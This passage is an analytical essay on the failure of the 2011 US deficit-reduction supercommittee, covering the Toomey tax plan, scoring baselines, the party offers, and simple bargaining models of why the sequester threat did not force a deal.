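Toomey then made the offer that became associated with his name, which was to limit tax deductions and use most of the money to cut every income-tax rate by about a fifth, lowering the top rate from 35 percent to 28 percent. CBPP gives the fullest breakdown in *Plan From Toomey, Other Republicans Not a First Step Toward Balanced Deficit*. Limiting tax breaks would have raised about $3.5 trillion, and the lower rates would have cost more than $3 trillion, leaving $250 billion for deficit reduction. The chained index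 would have added $41 billion in taxes. The plan would also have cut spending by about $875 billion, partly by raising the Medicare eligibility age from 65 to 67.

This was the first time Republicans on the committee had offered a substantial amount of new tax revenue. The Democrats thought it was too little, but Kerry began looking for ways to add to it, such as higher Medicare premiums for wealthier patients and sales of federal leases. A Republican aide remembered "real optimism" as the members left.

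The optimism soon faded. Democrats say Toomey's staff leaked the plan to the Washington Post the next day, before Democrats had time to consider it. They also say an analysis by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation showed very large tax cuts for multimillionaires. The details of Toomey's limit on deductions never became public, so outsiders based their estimates of who would gain on similar plans. Using one with a top rate of 30 percent, CBPP estimated that people earning over $1 million would gain an average of more than $30,000 a year, on top of what the Bush tax cuts already gave them.

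### How one plan could both raise and cut taxes

Republicans described Toomey's plan as a tax increase of nearly $300 billion, and Democrats described it as a tax cut of about $500 billion. Both figures were about right, because Republicans compared the plan with the tax rates of 2011 and Democrats compared it with the higher rates due in January 2013, when the Bush tax cuts were set to expire. The top rate, for example, was 35 percent in 2011 and was due to return to 39.6 percent. A bill that set it permanently at 37 percent would be a tax increase compared with 2011 and a tax cut compared with 2013.

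Analysts measure a bill against a baseline, a projection of what the government would collect and spend without it. Three baselines were in use in 2011. The "current law" baseline assumed that all the Bush tax cuts would expire on schedule, while the "current policy" baseline assumed that Congress would extend them all. The fiscal commission had used a third, "plausible" baseline, which assumed that only the tax cuts for high earners would expire. The table uses all three to measure offers from the committee and a plan by the Gang of Six, a bipartisan group of senators.

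| Change in tax revenue over ten years | Current policy | "Plausible" | Current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, 25 October | +$1,300 billion | +$434 billion | about −$2,300 billion |
| Republicans, 26 October | +$40 billion | −$826 billion | about −$3,500 billion |
| Toomey, 7 November | +$290 billion | about −$500 billion | about −$3,300 billion |
| Gang of Six | +$2,064 billion | +$1,198 billion | −$1,500 billion |

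The first two columns use CBPP's figures. The Tax Policy Center's *Does the Gang of Six Cut Taxes or Raise Them?* gives the current-law figure for the Gang of Six, which is about $3.6 trillion below the current-policy figure. Subtracting the same amount from the committee's offers gives rough current-law figures for them, assuming each offer would have kept the remaining Bush tax cuts. On that baseline, even the Democrats' $1.3 trillion tax increase becomes a tax cut of roughly $2.3 trillion.

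Members of both parties measured offers against current policy, so the baseline did not stop them from understanding each other's numbers. They disagreed about what would happen if they did nothing. In an opinion article after the talks ended, Van Hollen wrote that Republicans would raise $250 billion only if Democrats made permanent more than $800 billion of tax cuts for the wealthiest, a net loss of $550 billion. The six Republicans answered the same charge in their own article, arguing that it would make no sense for Congress to rewrite the tax code and then let the old increases undo it a year later. The Christian Post's *Republican Supercommittee Members* summarises both articles.

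The Republicans had a point about tax reform, since Congress couldn't both set a permanent top rate of 28 percent and let it rise to 39.6 percent. But Van Hollen was right that the law would bring in the $800 billion without a deal if Congress let those tax cuts expire. In the comparison between a deal and failure, that money belongs in w, the value of whatever else failure brings. It made failure look better to Democrats and worse to Republicans, and Toomey's plan would have eliminated it.

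### War savings and other accounting devices

Both parties also looked for savings that would hurt nobody, the largest of which came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. When the Congressional Budget Office projects spending that Congress renews each year, it assumes that the latest amount will continue and grow with inflation. Congress had provided $159 billion for the wars in 2011, so the office's projection for the next ten years came to $1.8 trillion, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *War Savings Gimmick Explained*. The government already planned to withdraw most of its troops and spend far less. A law limiting war spending to the planned amount would appear to save hundreds of billions of dollars compared with the projection.

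The committee considered counting as much as $700 billion of this, according to The Fiscal Times' *Super Committee War Scheme* (2011), a Washington Post report. Clyburn said on television that $917 billion was available and should go to creating jobs. After criticism from both parties, aides said the committee would use the money to pay for other measures instead of counting it towards its $1.2 trillion goal. Democrats wanted to extend a payroll tax cut and emergency unemployment benefits. Republicans wanted to cancel a cut in Medicare's payments to doctors and protect millions of households from the alternative minimum tax.

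Robert Bixby of the Concord Coalition, a group that favours balanced budgets, called the war savings "the mother of all budget gimmicks". Boehner had said the reductions were "already going to happen", but some Republicans who wanted to protect the Pentagon came to see them as a replacement for the automatic defence cuts. CBPP defended the idea, pointing out that Paul Ryan, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, had claimed about $1 trillion of the same savings in his budget that spring.

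A limit on war spending would have had some effect by making it harder for Congress to get around the Budget Control Act's caps by relabelling ordinary defence costs as war spending. But this does not justify using the full $700 billion to pay for new spending or tax cuts. Congress would have had to borrow that money, and the deficit would have been larger than if it had simply ended the wars.

In *Deficit Reduction Framework of Supercommittee Democrats* (2011), a hostile summary of the Democrats' November plan, the Senate Budget Committee left out the war savings and included the cost of the jobs package and the payments to doctors. Under this accounting, the plan's spending cuts fell from $1 trillion to $277 billion, while its tax increases stayed close to $1 trillion.

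Republicans used accounting devices too, counting about $100 billion from faster economic growth towards the savings in Toomey's plan, although official estimates normally left such effects out. They also counted as revenue $100 billion in higher fees and Medicare premiums, which official budget accounts treat as a reduction in spending. These two items raised Toomey's $290 billion to roughly $500 billion.

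### The last offers

On Friday 11 November, Murray told Hensarling in his office that Democrats would accept the "framework" of Toomey's plan but still wanted to negotiate how to reach its total. They countered with $400 billion in new taxes and $875 billion in spending cuts, including $275 billion from Medicare and Medicaid. CBPP's *Latest Democratic Offer Includes Further Compromise, Matches Overall Numbers of Toomey Proposal* notes that the totals were almost the same as Toomey's. But the Democrats' offer left the Bush tax cuts to a later Congress and did not raise the Medicare eligibility age.

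Two days later, Baucus, Kerry and Van Hollen met in Murray's office to discuss a possible new proposal from Camp, Portman and Upton that would have gone beyond Toomey's. The New York Times reported that the Democrats began to see the outlines of a deal that evening, apparently with support from at least one Republican. By Monday the prospect of that deal was gone. Democrats say the Republicans backed away from meaningful revenue, while Republicans say the Democrats "had moved the goal posts" by demanding more revenue for any substantial change to benefits. Nobody has produced a text from that weekend that would show who changed position.

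The Republicans' last offer was much smaller. It would have saved $643 billion, about half the committee's target, without changing Medicare, Medicaid or Social Security. About $543 billion would have come from spending cuts, fees and other non-tax revenue, including $121 billion from higher pension contributions by federal civilian workers. Closing a tax break for corporate jets would have raised $3 billion, and lower interest costs made up the rest. The package would have roughly halved the automatic cuts.

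The two sides disagreed about how much revenue the Republican contingency plan would raise. Boehner's aides counted $229 billion in new revenue and fees, while Democrats counted only the $3 billion from jets, according to SHINE's *US Democrats reject latest deficit-cutting plan*. A Democratic aide called the offer "laughable and disappointing" in CBS News's *Supercommittee Dems rebuff GOP contingency plan*.

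Accounts of how the Democrats received the offer also conflict. The New York Times reports that Boehner took it to Reid on Thursday 17 November and that Reid rejected it out of hand. Reuters reports that the two leaders met for fifteen minutes that week and barely mentioned the committee. According to Newsday's *Distrust, party issues sink supercommittee*, the two leaders' chiefs of staff were still negotiating on Friday, and the talks collapsed when someone leaked a proposal moments after Reid's aide had turned it down. These may be accounts of different conversations, but in all of them the leaders' offices had taken over from the twelve members.

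| Date | Offer | Total savings | New tax revenue | Health and pension cuts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October | Democrats | $3 trillion, before a jobs package | $1.3 trillion | $475 billion from health; slower growth in Social Security, about $90 billion | Current policy |
| 26 October | Republicans | $2.2 trillion, including $200 billion from growth | $40 billion | $685 billion from health; the same change to Social Security | Current policy |
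| 7 November | Democrats | $2.3 trillion, before a jobs package | $1 trillion | $400 billion from health; Social Security change dropped | Current policy |
| 7 November | Toomey | $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in different accounts | $290 billion | $275 billion from health, perhaps more through premiums; slower growth in Social Security | Current policy |
| 11 November | Democrats | $1.5 trillion | $400 billion | $275 billion from health | Current policy |
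| 17 November | Republicans | $643 billion | $3 billion | No health cuts; $121 billion in federal workers' pension contributions | Not reported |

### How close they came

Espo wrote that the committee "never came close", but Portman told the Dayton Daily News in 2013 that he thought it had at one point been very close to agreement. The offers give some support to both views. Toomey's plan and the Democrats' reply were about $110 billion apart on taxes, or $11 billion a year, on the current-policy baseline, but about $900 billion apart if the tax cuts for high earners were assumed to expire anyway. The members had nearly agreed on the totals but were still far apart on the Bush tax cuts, and no account describes seven of them accepting the same plan.

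Both sides later exaggerated what the other had refused. Toomey said that the Democrats had refused any meaningful deficit reduction without $1 trillion in tax increases, but their offer of 11 November asked for $400 billion. *Uneasy Next Steps on Deficit* (Krawzak, 2011) quotes Kerry listing revenue figures that he said Republicans had turned down, from $1 trillion to $250 billion. But Toomey had himself offered $250 billion, and the Republicans had turned down that amount only when it came without lower tax rates.

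### The announcement and the reaction

A few members kept talking through the weekend of 19 November. The deadline for cost estimates was midnight on Monday the 21st. That day, Kerry proposed several hundred billion dollars in new revenue and suggested that the two tax-writing committees work out the details, including the top rates. Republicans dismissed the offer as too little, too late.

Late that afternoon, Murray and Hensarling announced in a written statement that they would not be able to present "any bipartisan agreement" before the deadline. They said they hoped Congress would build on the committee's work. Democrats had wanted the co-chairs to appear together in public, but the two sides could not agree on that, according to The Fiscal Times' *Super Committee*.

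The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell more than 2 percent that day. The statement came out after the market closed, but investors had expected the failure since the weekend. They were also worried about government debt in Europe, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the committee caused. Krawzak reports no major reaction in the bond market, where doubts about the government's ability to pay should have been most visible.

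Standard & Poor's, the rating agency that had downgraded federal debt in August, left its rating and outlook unchanged. It said it expected the Budget Control Act's spending caps to stay in force and that easing them could put downward pressure on the rating. Obama promised the same day to veto any attempt to cancel the automatic cuts without comparable savings.

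## The view that the penalty was too distant and too easy to undo

When Obama promised the veto on 21 November, he also told Congress that it had "still got a year to figure it out" (White House, *Statement by the President on the Supercommittee*, 2011). The committee had just missed its deadline, and the automatic cuts would not take effect for another thirteen months.

Thurber argues that a Congress that really wanted to force the committee to act would not have delayed the cuts for more than a year. He thinks the committee was "predestined to fail" and that its real function was to postpone the hard decisions until after the 2012 election. Others doubted that the cuts would happen, since Congress had created them by an ordinary law and could cancel them with another. These are separate complaints, because a distant penalty can still be certain to take effect.

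The weakest part of Thurber's case is his inference from the delay that Congress was not serious. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the debt deal gives a different reason for the delay, which is that cuts before 2013 might have harmed the recovery from the recession. That is a good reason, but the delay had the same effect on the bargaining whatever the motive.

### What waiting offered each side

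The year's delay mattered more because of what could happen in the meantime than because people often care less about distant losses. That tendency alone would not have been enough to ruin the threat. In the base case, each bloc loses 6 under the deal and 10 under the penalty, so it would have to discount the penalty by 40 percent before it stopped preferring the deal. Ordinary interest rates would reduce the penalty's weight by only a few percent.

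Congress could make the same deal later. Even if both blocs were certain the cuts would start on 2 January 2013, and both preferred a deal, they had little reason to settle by 23 November 2011, because a deal in December 2012 would also have prevented the cuts. By waiting, they would lose the guaranteed vote, which was a real loss, but they would learn who had won the election before conceding anything. The debt-limit talks in July 2011 had not allowed such a delay, because by the end a default was only days away.

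Some members were already planning for a later deal before the deadline. On 13 November, Hensarling said there could be "a two-step process" for tax reform, which would have left the details to the tax-writing committees (The Washington Times, 2011). The same day, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from the Gang of Six, said that if the supercommittee failed, the larger plans from his group or the fiscal commission ought to get a vote (Government Executive, *Sequestration isn't a sure thing*, 2011).

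Democrats could expect a stronger bargaining position at the end of 2012, when the Bush tax cuts would expire. The White House argued that if there was no balanced deal by then, Obama could use his veto alone to block an extension of the tax cuts for high earners, which would reduce the deficit by nearly $1 trillion. Even if he lost the election, he would still be president then, because his term ran until 20 January 2013.

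The same expiry gave Republicans a reason to settle early. *GOP co-chair*, an Associated Press report (Flaherty, 2011), quotes Toomey defending his tax plan as a way to avoid "this huge tax increase that's coming otherwise". But if Republicans waited, they might win the presidency and the Senate. They could then restore any tax cuts that had expired and rewrite the automatic spending cuts to suit themselves.

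Both parties can expect to win the next election, even though only one of them will. Suppose that leaving the dispute to the voters is worth 6 to the winning bloc and −6 to the losing bloc, and that each bloc puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent. Each bloc then values waiting at 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 6 = 2.4. This value is part of w, the value of anything else that failure brings, so each bloc expects to lose 7.6 from failure instead of 10. With these numbers, both blocs would still accept a deal in which they lose 6, but the advantage of accepting it falls from 4 to 1.6.

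Opinion polls gave neither party much reason to fear that voters would blame it alone. Thurber cites a CNN poll from 11 to 13 November in which 42 percent said Republicans would be more responsible for a failure, 32 percent said Democrats would and 19 percent blamed both. In a Gallup poll on the day of the announcement, 55 percent blamed both sides equally. Thurber suggests that the parties may have seen such figures as partly justifying inaction. Somewhat more respondents blamed Republicans than Democrats in both polls, so if blame affected the bargaining, it should have made Republicans slightly more willing to settle.

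### Early talk of undoing the cuts

Members of Congress began looking for ways out of the arrangement as soon as the Act passed. Their ideas, according to Thurber, included abolishing the committee before it reached a deal, voting down its plan, having the standing committees write a different package, and repealing the trigger if the committee failed. Within a month of the start of negotiations, he writes, members were discussing how they would "fix" the cuts, especially those to defence.

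By early November, senior Republicans were saying publicly that the automatic cuts could be undone. John McCain of Arizona, the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said of them, "it's something we passed; we can reverse it." Chapman (2011) quotes the remark in a newspaper column, *Still Dodging Our Harsh Budget Reality*, and adds that other Republicans in both chambers had also called for repeal. Obama's defence secretary, Leon Panetta, opposed the defence cuts too.

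Members of the committee made similar remarks, which are better evidence than McCain's because he was not on it. On 13 November, Toomey said that if the committee failed, it was "very likely that Congress would reconsider the configuration" of the cuts. Two days later, when the committee still had eight days to reach agreement, Hensarling told CNBC, "We've got 13 months to find a smarter way to do it," as The Washington Times reported. On the final weekend, Kyl said on television that even if the committee failed, there would be a chance to "work around the sequester", according to Lincoln Daily News (2011).

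These three wanted to change the cuts rather than abandon them. Toomey said in the same interview that the cuts had to occur, though perhaps "in a different fashion", and Hensarling said he was committed to the full amount of deficit reduction. They hoped to avoid the defence cuts, the half of the penalty that negotiators had aimed at Republicans.

These remarks may not fully reflect what the members privately expected. Negotiators have a reason to sound unafraid of the alternative. By mid-November the talks were going badly, and members may have been preparing their supporters for failure. Neither explanation works as well for the schemes that Thurber dates to August, before the committee had met.

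### Whether Congress can bind itself

Legal scholars have made McCain's argument at length. Elster's account of precommitment, as Ho quotes it, requires an act that changes the outside world in a way "that can be undone only (if at all) with some cost or effort". Ulysses met this standard by having his crew tie him up and ordering them to ignore him when he begged for release. Simply resolving to ignore the Sirens would not have counted.

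Ho finds very little that can hold Congress to its own commitments. A later law overrides an earlier one, and courts will not hold a legislature to its predecessors' promises. In 1879 the Supreme Court rejected an Ohio law that tried to fix the location of a county seat permanently. Courts are also reluctant to make Congress follow procedures it has written into law. When Congress waived one such rule to vote again on a gas pipeline in Alaska, Senator Howard Metzenbaum sued, but the court treated the matter as a political question and declined to intervene.

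The legal scholar Kate Stith, writing about the 1985 sequester, suggested that automatic cuts might still make spending harder because a later Congress would in effect have to act twice, once to approve the spending it wanted and once to lift the restriction. Ho answers that Congress can do both in a single bill with the same votes. Any majority large enough to break the rule can therefore also repeal it, and she concludes that "the only real cost is political".

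Ho argues that when such rules work, it is because people think it is wrong to break a rule they have already agreed to. She calls this belief "legalism", a term she takes from the political theorist Judith Shklar. Boehner expressed it in November 2011 when he was speaking about the automatic cuts. "Yes, I would feel bound by it," he said. "It was part of the agreement" (reprinted in Reason, 2011). But in 2012 he announced that House Republicans would advance a bill to undo the defence cuts, according to The Nation's *Momentum to Stop Defense Cuts Mounts*.

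A related weakness of the base case is its assumption that nobody can escape the penalty. Once the committee has failed, each bloc loses 10 if the cuts go ahead and nothing if Congress cancels them, so both should vote to cancel them. Repeal needed the consent of largely the same parties that the penalty had to hurt.

However, Ho's argument applies to Congress as a whole, and in 2011 neither party controlled it. Repeal needed a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. (Ho acknowledges that her claim about simple majorities assumes the Senate would be willing to override the filibuster.) Each party could therefore hold the other to the cuts, which would take effect unless Congress passed a law to stop them. The deadlock that made a deal so difficult also made the cuts hard to undo, and by Elster's test undoing them would have taken a fair amount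 of "cost or effort".

The parties also wanted to avoid the cuts in different ways. Republicans who wanted to spare defence while keeping the total would have had to move the cuts onto domestic programmes, which Democrats were trying to protect. Cancelling all the cuts would have spared both defence and domestic programmes, but Republicans would have had to give up savings they had demanded in return for raising the debt limit. According to Financial Advisor, John Chambers of Standard & Poor's had warned in October that cancelling the cuts could also hurt the government's credit rating.

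### How much doubt it takes

The threat could fail even if repeal was far from certain. Keep everything in the base case the same except p, the chance that a bloc escapes the penalty without giving anything up, and raise it from zero to 50 percent. Failure is now worth

(1 − 0.5) × (−10) + 0 = −5

The deal is still worth −6 to each bloc, so both refuse it. If p is the chance that the cuts are undone, the threat stops working once p rises above 40 percent, the point where (1 − p) × 10 = 6, even though the cuts are as severe as before.

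The table shows the value of failure to a bloc at several probabilities of escaping the penalty. One column adds the earlier assumption that each bloc is 70 percent confident of winning the election. Another doubles the penalty instead. In every column, a bloc refuses the deal if failure is worth more than −6.

| Chance of escape | Base case | With confidence about the election | With the penalty doubled |
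|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | −7.6 | −20 |
| 20% | −8 | −5.6 (refuse) | −16 |
| 40% | −6 (no preference) | −3.6 (refuse) | −12 |
| 50% | −5 (refuse) | −2.6 (refuse) | −10 |
| 75% | −2.5 (refuse) | −0.1 (refuse) | −5 (refuse) |
| Tipping point | 40% | 16% | 70% |

Confidence about the election was not enough by itself to prevent a deal, but it lowers the perceived chance of the cuts disappearing at which a party would refuse one from 40 percent to 16 percent. This is the best case for the view because it needs only two modest errors. Each party has to slightly overrate its chances in November 2012 and see perhaps a one-in-five chance that the cuts will disappear.

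Doubling the penalty strengthens the incentive to make a deal if the chance of escape stays the same, but Stith pointed out that a harsher sequester gives Congress more reason to repeal it. If doubling the penalty raised the chance of escape from 30 percent to 75 percent, the expected penalty for failure would fall from 7 to 5, and both blocs would refuse a deal they would otherwise have accepted.

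Doubt within one party about whether the cuts would happen could be enough to prevent a deal. If Democrats were certain of the cuts but Republicans saw a 50 percent chance of escaping them, Republicans would refuse to make a deal.

### Whether members believed the threat in time

Obama's veto threat was meant to bring p close to zero. Krawzak reported that Reid also said he would oppose any rollback without a balanced plan to reduce the deficit. Republicans did not have the votes to override a veto, so they could not undo the cuts on their own while Obama was president.

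His statement came too late to influence the committee, whose co-chairs had already announced that they had failed to agree. But the White House had issued a similar warning on 11 November, twelve days before the deadline. Carney also told reporters, while the committee was still working, that Obama had told the co-chairs he would "not accept any measure" to turn off the trigger. Toomey and Hensarling were talking about reshaping the cuts after the 11 November warning, so they had either discounted it or were thinking of a time when someone else might be president. Obama could not make promises for a successor. If he lost the election, the cuts would have been in effect for less than three weeks when he left office, with almost nine years still to run.

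Members of both parties expected the total savings to survive. Weyl (2011), in *Sequester Becomes Silver Lining*, reported what several of them said on the final weekend. Kyl said that $1.2 trillion in savings would occur "one way or the other", and Toomey said, "We're going to get the spending cuts anyway." Becerra, a Democrat, also counted the $1.2 trillion as savings and warned against reducing it. The law firm Crowell & Moring judged in a note to clients the next day, *The "Super Committee" Failed* (2011), that neither Congress nor the president was likely to abandon the total, although some members wanted to exempt more programmes.

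The evidence therefore supports the view mainly for Republicans, some of whom thought they had a good chance of escaping the defence cuts. There is much less evidence that Democrats expected to escape the domestic ones. Murray asked reporters whether members were willing to live with the cuts and, if not, whether there was a way to share the sacrifice, which sounds more like a later deal than a repeal. Doubts among Republicans alone would have been enough to prevent agreement, but nobody has shown that any Republican rejected a particular offer because he expected to rescue the defence budget.

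The cuts took effect in March 2013, after Congress postponed them by two months. That proves the threat was real, but it is weak evidence of whether the committee believed it in the autumn of 2011. If a bloc had correctly estimated a 50 percent chance of escape, the cuts would still have happened half the time. The people who expected changes were also partly right, since the budget the House passed in December 2013 cancelled $63 billion of the cuts, according to The Washington Times (2013).

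Events as the cuts drew near are a better test of whether distance was the problem. In November 2012, Jeff Wrase, the chief economist of the Senate Finance Committee, compared the supercommittee to "a can with nails" that Congress had kicked down the road anyway, and suggested that Congress now needed "an exploding can" (The Washington Times, 2012). By then the election was over, and the tax increases and spending cuts were only weeks away. Congress settled the dispute over the Bush tax cuts at the start of January, which suggests that a close deadline helps. But it only postponed the automatic cuts, and two months later it let them begin. Thurber thinks the delay helped doom the committee, but he calls the parties' disagreement over taxes and benefits "almost certainly the biggest single factor".

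## The view that one side could live with the penalty

Even if every member had been certain that the automatic cuts would happen on schedule, the threat would have worked only on people who wanted to avoid them, and some Republicans did not. Two weeks before the cuts began, Representative Mike Pompeo of Kansas said voters would see them as "a home run", according to The Washington Times (2013). Steve Scalise, who led a large group of House conservatives, told the paper that the one thing worse than cutting defence this way was "not to have the sequester at all".

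If enough Republicans already felt this way in the autumn of 2011, the committee was negotiating under a penalty that threatened Democrats but offered Republicans something closer to what they wanted.

### Who disliked the default

The legal scholar Michael Dorf made this argument in *So Much For Sequester Leverage* in April 2013, just after Congress had eased the flight delays caused by the cuts. Dorf (2013) describes the sequester as a penalty default that his own party, the Democrats, had misjudged. They assumed that Republicans would be as eager to rescue the military budget as Democrats were to rescue social programmes, but many newer Republicans cared less about defence spending than the previous generation had. Dorf writes that the sequester was "win-win" for the libertarians among them, because they got cuts they wanted and could blame Obama for them.

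Ho builds on Dorf's point with a second idea from contract law. A "majoritarian" default fills a gap with the term that most parties would have chosen anyway, so they have little reason to replace it. Ferejohn and Friedman (2006), in *Toward a Political Theory of Constitutional Default Rules*, had already applied such categories to constitutional law, and Ho draws on their article. For members who wanted a drastically smaller government, she argues, the sequester was a default of this kind. It made failure cheaper for them and more expensive for everyone who disliked the cuts. (The name is a little confusing here, since these members did not need to be a majority of anything.)

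Under Boardman's definition, a contract default can be a penalty default even if only one party dislikes it. Such a default can work because that party can propose a different term, and the other party may not object much. On the supercommittee, each side strongly objected to the other's terms and either could block a plan, so a penalty that only one side disliked could easily fail to produce a deal.

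### What each party kept if the talks failed

Obama called the cuts "dumb, arbitrary" as they took effect. In *The Sequester May Be Dumb—But It Isn't Arbitrary*, the political scientist Patashnik (2013) accepts that they may have been dumb but argues that the choice of what to cut closely followed the parties' priorities. Republicans cared most about low taxes and Democrats about benefit programmes. The sequester raised no taxes and spared Social Security, Medicaid and most of Medicare. Patashnik quotes Joseph White and Aaron Wildavsky's observation that "what cannot be cut has priority over what can", which they made about the 1985 law, whose automatic cuts could reach only about 40 percent of federal spending.

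The threat was weaker than its size suggested. A large deal would have required Republicans to accept higher taxes and Democrats to accept lower spending on Medicare and Social Security. Failure would instead cut defence and annual domestic programmes, which mattered less to them. A party could still benefit from giving up a little of what it valued most to avoid a large cut to something it valued less, so these priorities alone do not prove that the penalty was too weak.

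The White House had presented the exemptions as a victory. In its fact sheet on the 2011 agreement, it said that Obama had rejected enforcement mechanisms that would have forced cuts to programmes for the poor. It also predicted that the automatic cuts would be "unacceptable to many Republicans and Democrats alike". The administration was telling Democrats both that failure would be intolerable and that it had protected the programmes they cared about most.

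Some liberals wanted the cuts to go ahead because they would reduce defense spending. "We should let it happen," said Howard Dean, a former chairman of the Democratic National Committee, in HuffPost's *Howard Dean On Sequester*. He admitted that the cuts would hurt things he cared about, but told Democrats that "you are not going to get another chance to cut the defense budget" as much as he thought necessary. The Week made a similar argument in the title of *How liberals unwittingly won the sequester*, though the article also reported that many liberals were frustrated because the public could not see the damage.

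Few elected Democrats agreed with Dean. HuffPost noted that his advice was the opposite of what the party's leaders in Congress wanted. GBH's *GOP on the sequester many messages but mostly the same point* (2013) found that almost any Democrat on Capitol Hill would call the sequester bad and say that a mix of spending cuts and closed tax loopholes should replace it. A year earlier, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *DoD Spending May Depend on Internal GOP Debate*, Democrats had signalled that they would give up the cuts in return for higher taxes on high incomes. The exemptions probably made failure easier for Democrats to bear, but few came to prefer it.

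### The forecast that Republicans would protect defence

Obama agreed to the automatic cuts because he believed Republicans would accept tax increases to save the military budget, according to The New York Times' *Acceptance of Defense Cuts Signals Shift in G.O.P. Focus* (2013). Republicans and some Democrats told the paper this had been a major miscalculation.

A few years earlier, it would have been reasonable to expect Republicans to refuse military cuts. The Daily Beast's *The New GOP* (2013) quotes the journalist Joshua Green, who explains that the party's anti-tax and pro-defence wings had never had to compete, because Republican leaders had given tax cuts to one and military spending to the other and let the deficit grow. The sequester forced the party to choose between them. Time's *The Sequester and the GOP's Wobbly 'Stool'* called this the first conflict between the two wings since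 at least the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the anti-tax wing won.

Representative Tom Cole of Oklahoma told The New York Times that "fiscal questions trump defense in a way they never would have after 9/11." He added that the war in Iraq was over and that Republicans wanted "to secure the cuts". Cole had said of his newer colleagues, in a New Yorker article that The American Conservative quotes, "Their 9/11 is the fiscal crisis." The Christian Science Monitor's *What sequester says about who's controlling the Republican Party* suggests that the Iraq war had also discredited the defence hawks, and that anger at President Bush's war spending had helped to create the Tea Party.

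The forecast also failed to account for the many Republican voters who wanted the domestic cuts, the half of the penalty that negotiators had counted as a threat to Democrats. A Pew Research Center survey found that about half of Republicans and Republican-leaning people agreed with the Tea Party. Those who agreed preferred cutting federal spending to increasing it in areas such as education and energy, while other Republicans, like Democrats, preferred increases.

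The negotiators could have foreseen some of this. In February 2011, while the House was debating that year's spending, Campbell, a California Republican, proposed deeper cuts to defence and homeland security, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group. Duncan, a Tennessee Republican, argued in support that the country could no longer afford to outspend all the world's other militaries combined. The conservative columnist Pat Buchanan wrote that the debt-limit deal had scheduled a clash of "fiscal hawks versus security hawks".

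Plenty of Republicans were still security hawks. John McCain called the cuts "outrageous and shameful" and hinted that he might close tax loopholes to soften them. Democrats had expected Republicans like Howard "Buck" McKeon, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, never to accept the cuts. CBS News' *Tensions emerge within Republican Party as sequestration looms* reports that on the day they began, he told Obama and Boehner not to plan on taking "one more cent" from defence. WNYC's *GOP Should Welcome the Spending Cuts They Bargained For* notes that he regretted having backed the law. Yet he had also just told The New York Times that Republicans agreed on where they were trying to go, and that it was hard to defend the country without putting its finances in order. He hated the cuts, but he did not sound ready to vote for a tax increase to stop them.

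Most of these remarks date from 2013, so they are limited evidence about the 2011 committee. By 2013, American troops had left Iraq and the Republicans had lost a presidential election. Attitudes kept changing. In 2015, The Week's *The GOP war over defense spending* reported that hawks had "reasserted their supremacy" and that Boehner wanted billions more for war even if the deficit grew, although the House Budget Committee resisted.

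Better evidence comes from the committee itself. At one point the Democrats offered to reduce the automatic defence cuts by a dollar for every dollar of new revenue in a deal, according to CBPP's *50/50 Split on Defense/Non-Defense Cuts*. The Republicans refused, which may mean they would rather have lost a dollar of defence spending than raised a dollar of tax. But Republicans who expected to reverse the defence cuts later, as some said they did, would also have refused.

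### Changing one number

In the base case, each bloc loses 10 from the penalty and 6 from the deal. Suppose Republicans instead lose only 4 from the penalty, and everything else stays the same. They now prefer the penalty to the deal, so they refuse the deal and it fails, even though Democrats still lose 10 from the penalty.

A harsher penalty would win this bloc over only if the bloc loses from the cuts. In the case where doubling the cuts would make it lose 8, it would then accept the deal, and any increase to more than one and a half times the original cuts would be enough. If the bloc instead gains 2 from the cuts, doubling them raises its gain to 4, and the deal goes from being worse than failure by 8 to being worse by 10. In that case, larger cuts only make the bloc less willing to accept the deal, however large they are.

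These cases differ in how a Republican feels about each half of the cuts. The table uses invented numbers to compare the value of failure with that of a deal, which is set at −6.

| Republican member | Defence half | Domestic half | Value of failure | With the cuts doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears the defence cuts and has no view on the rest, as in the base case | −10 | 0 | −10 (accept deal) | −20 (accept deal) |
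| Minds the defence cuts less and likes the domestic ones | −6 | +2 | −4 (refuse deal) | −8 (accept deal) |
| Does not mind the defence cuts and likes the domestic ones | 0 | +2 | +2 (refuse deal) | +4 (refuse deal) |

Bornstein (2013), in *The Shutdown Is Over But Sequester Carries On*, compares the sequester to nuclear deterrence, which works only while each side values what it stands to lose. He argues that once the Tea Party was involved, the other players should have "collaborated to put the knives away". That advice is right for the case in the third row of the table, but it may be wrong for the one in the second, where a harsher penalty would have worked.

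It therefore matters which row describes the people whose votes counted. Pompeo and Scalise were not on the supercommittee, where a plan needed only one of the six Republicans to join the Democrats. That plan could then have passed the House without most of the Tea Party, because it was guaranteed a vote. The committee's Republicans did not sound as though they belonged in the third row. Toomey, Hensarling and Kyl all spoke of rearranging the cuts, which they probably would not have done if they had liked them as written.

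They may not have fitted the second row exactly either. Take a hawk who loses 10 from the defence half and gains 2 from the domestic half. Failure is worth −8, so this member accepts the deal. Now add a 50 percent chance that Congress rescues defence and leaves the domestic cuts alone. Failure becomes

0.5 × (−10) + 2 = −3

and the hawk refuses. This combines the present argument with the one about escape, and it seems to me the most plausible account of the committee's Republicans because it does not require them to be indifferent to the military.

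These examples hold the deal fixed, but negotiators can change its terms. Louk and Gamage (2014), in *Preventing Government Shutdowns*, start from the standard lesson of negotiation theory that the consequences of failure shape what people demand beforehand. If Republicans would lose 4 from failure and Democrats 10, both would prefer a deal in which Republicans lose 3 and Democrats lose 9, and the total loss is the same as in the original deal. An unequal penalty of this kind should shift the terms toward the side it hurts less rather than prevent a deal. A bloc that gains 2 from the cuts is harder to satisfy. A deal that matched that gain with the same total loss would leave Democrats losing 14, and they would prefer the cuts.

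In less than three weeks, Democrats on the committee cut their demand for new taxes by more than two-thirds. They moved much further than the Republicans did, although they also withdrew some of their own concessions. The unequal penalty explains this shift on taxes better than it explains why the talks ended without a deal.

### The tax increases that the trigger left out

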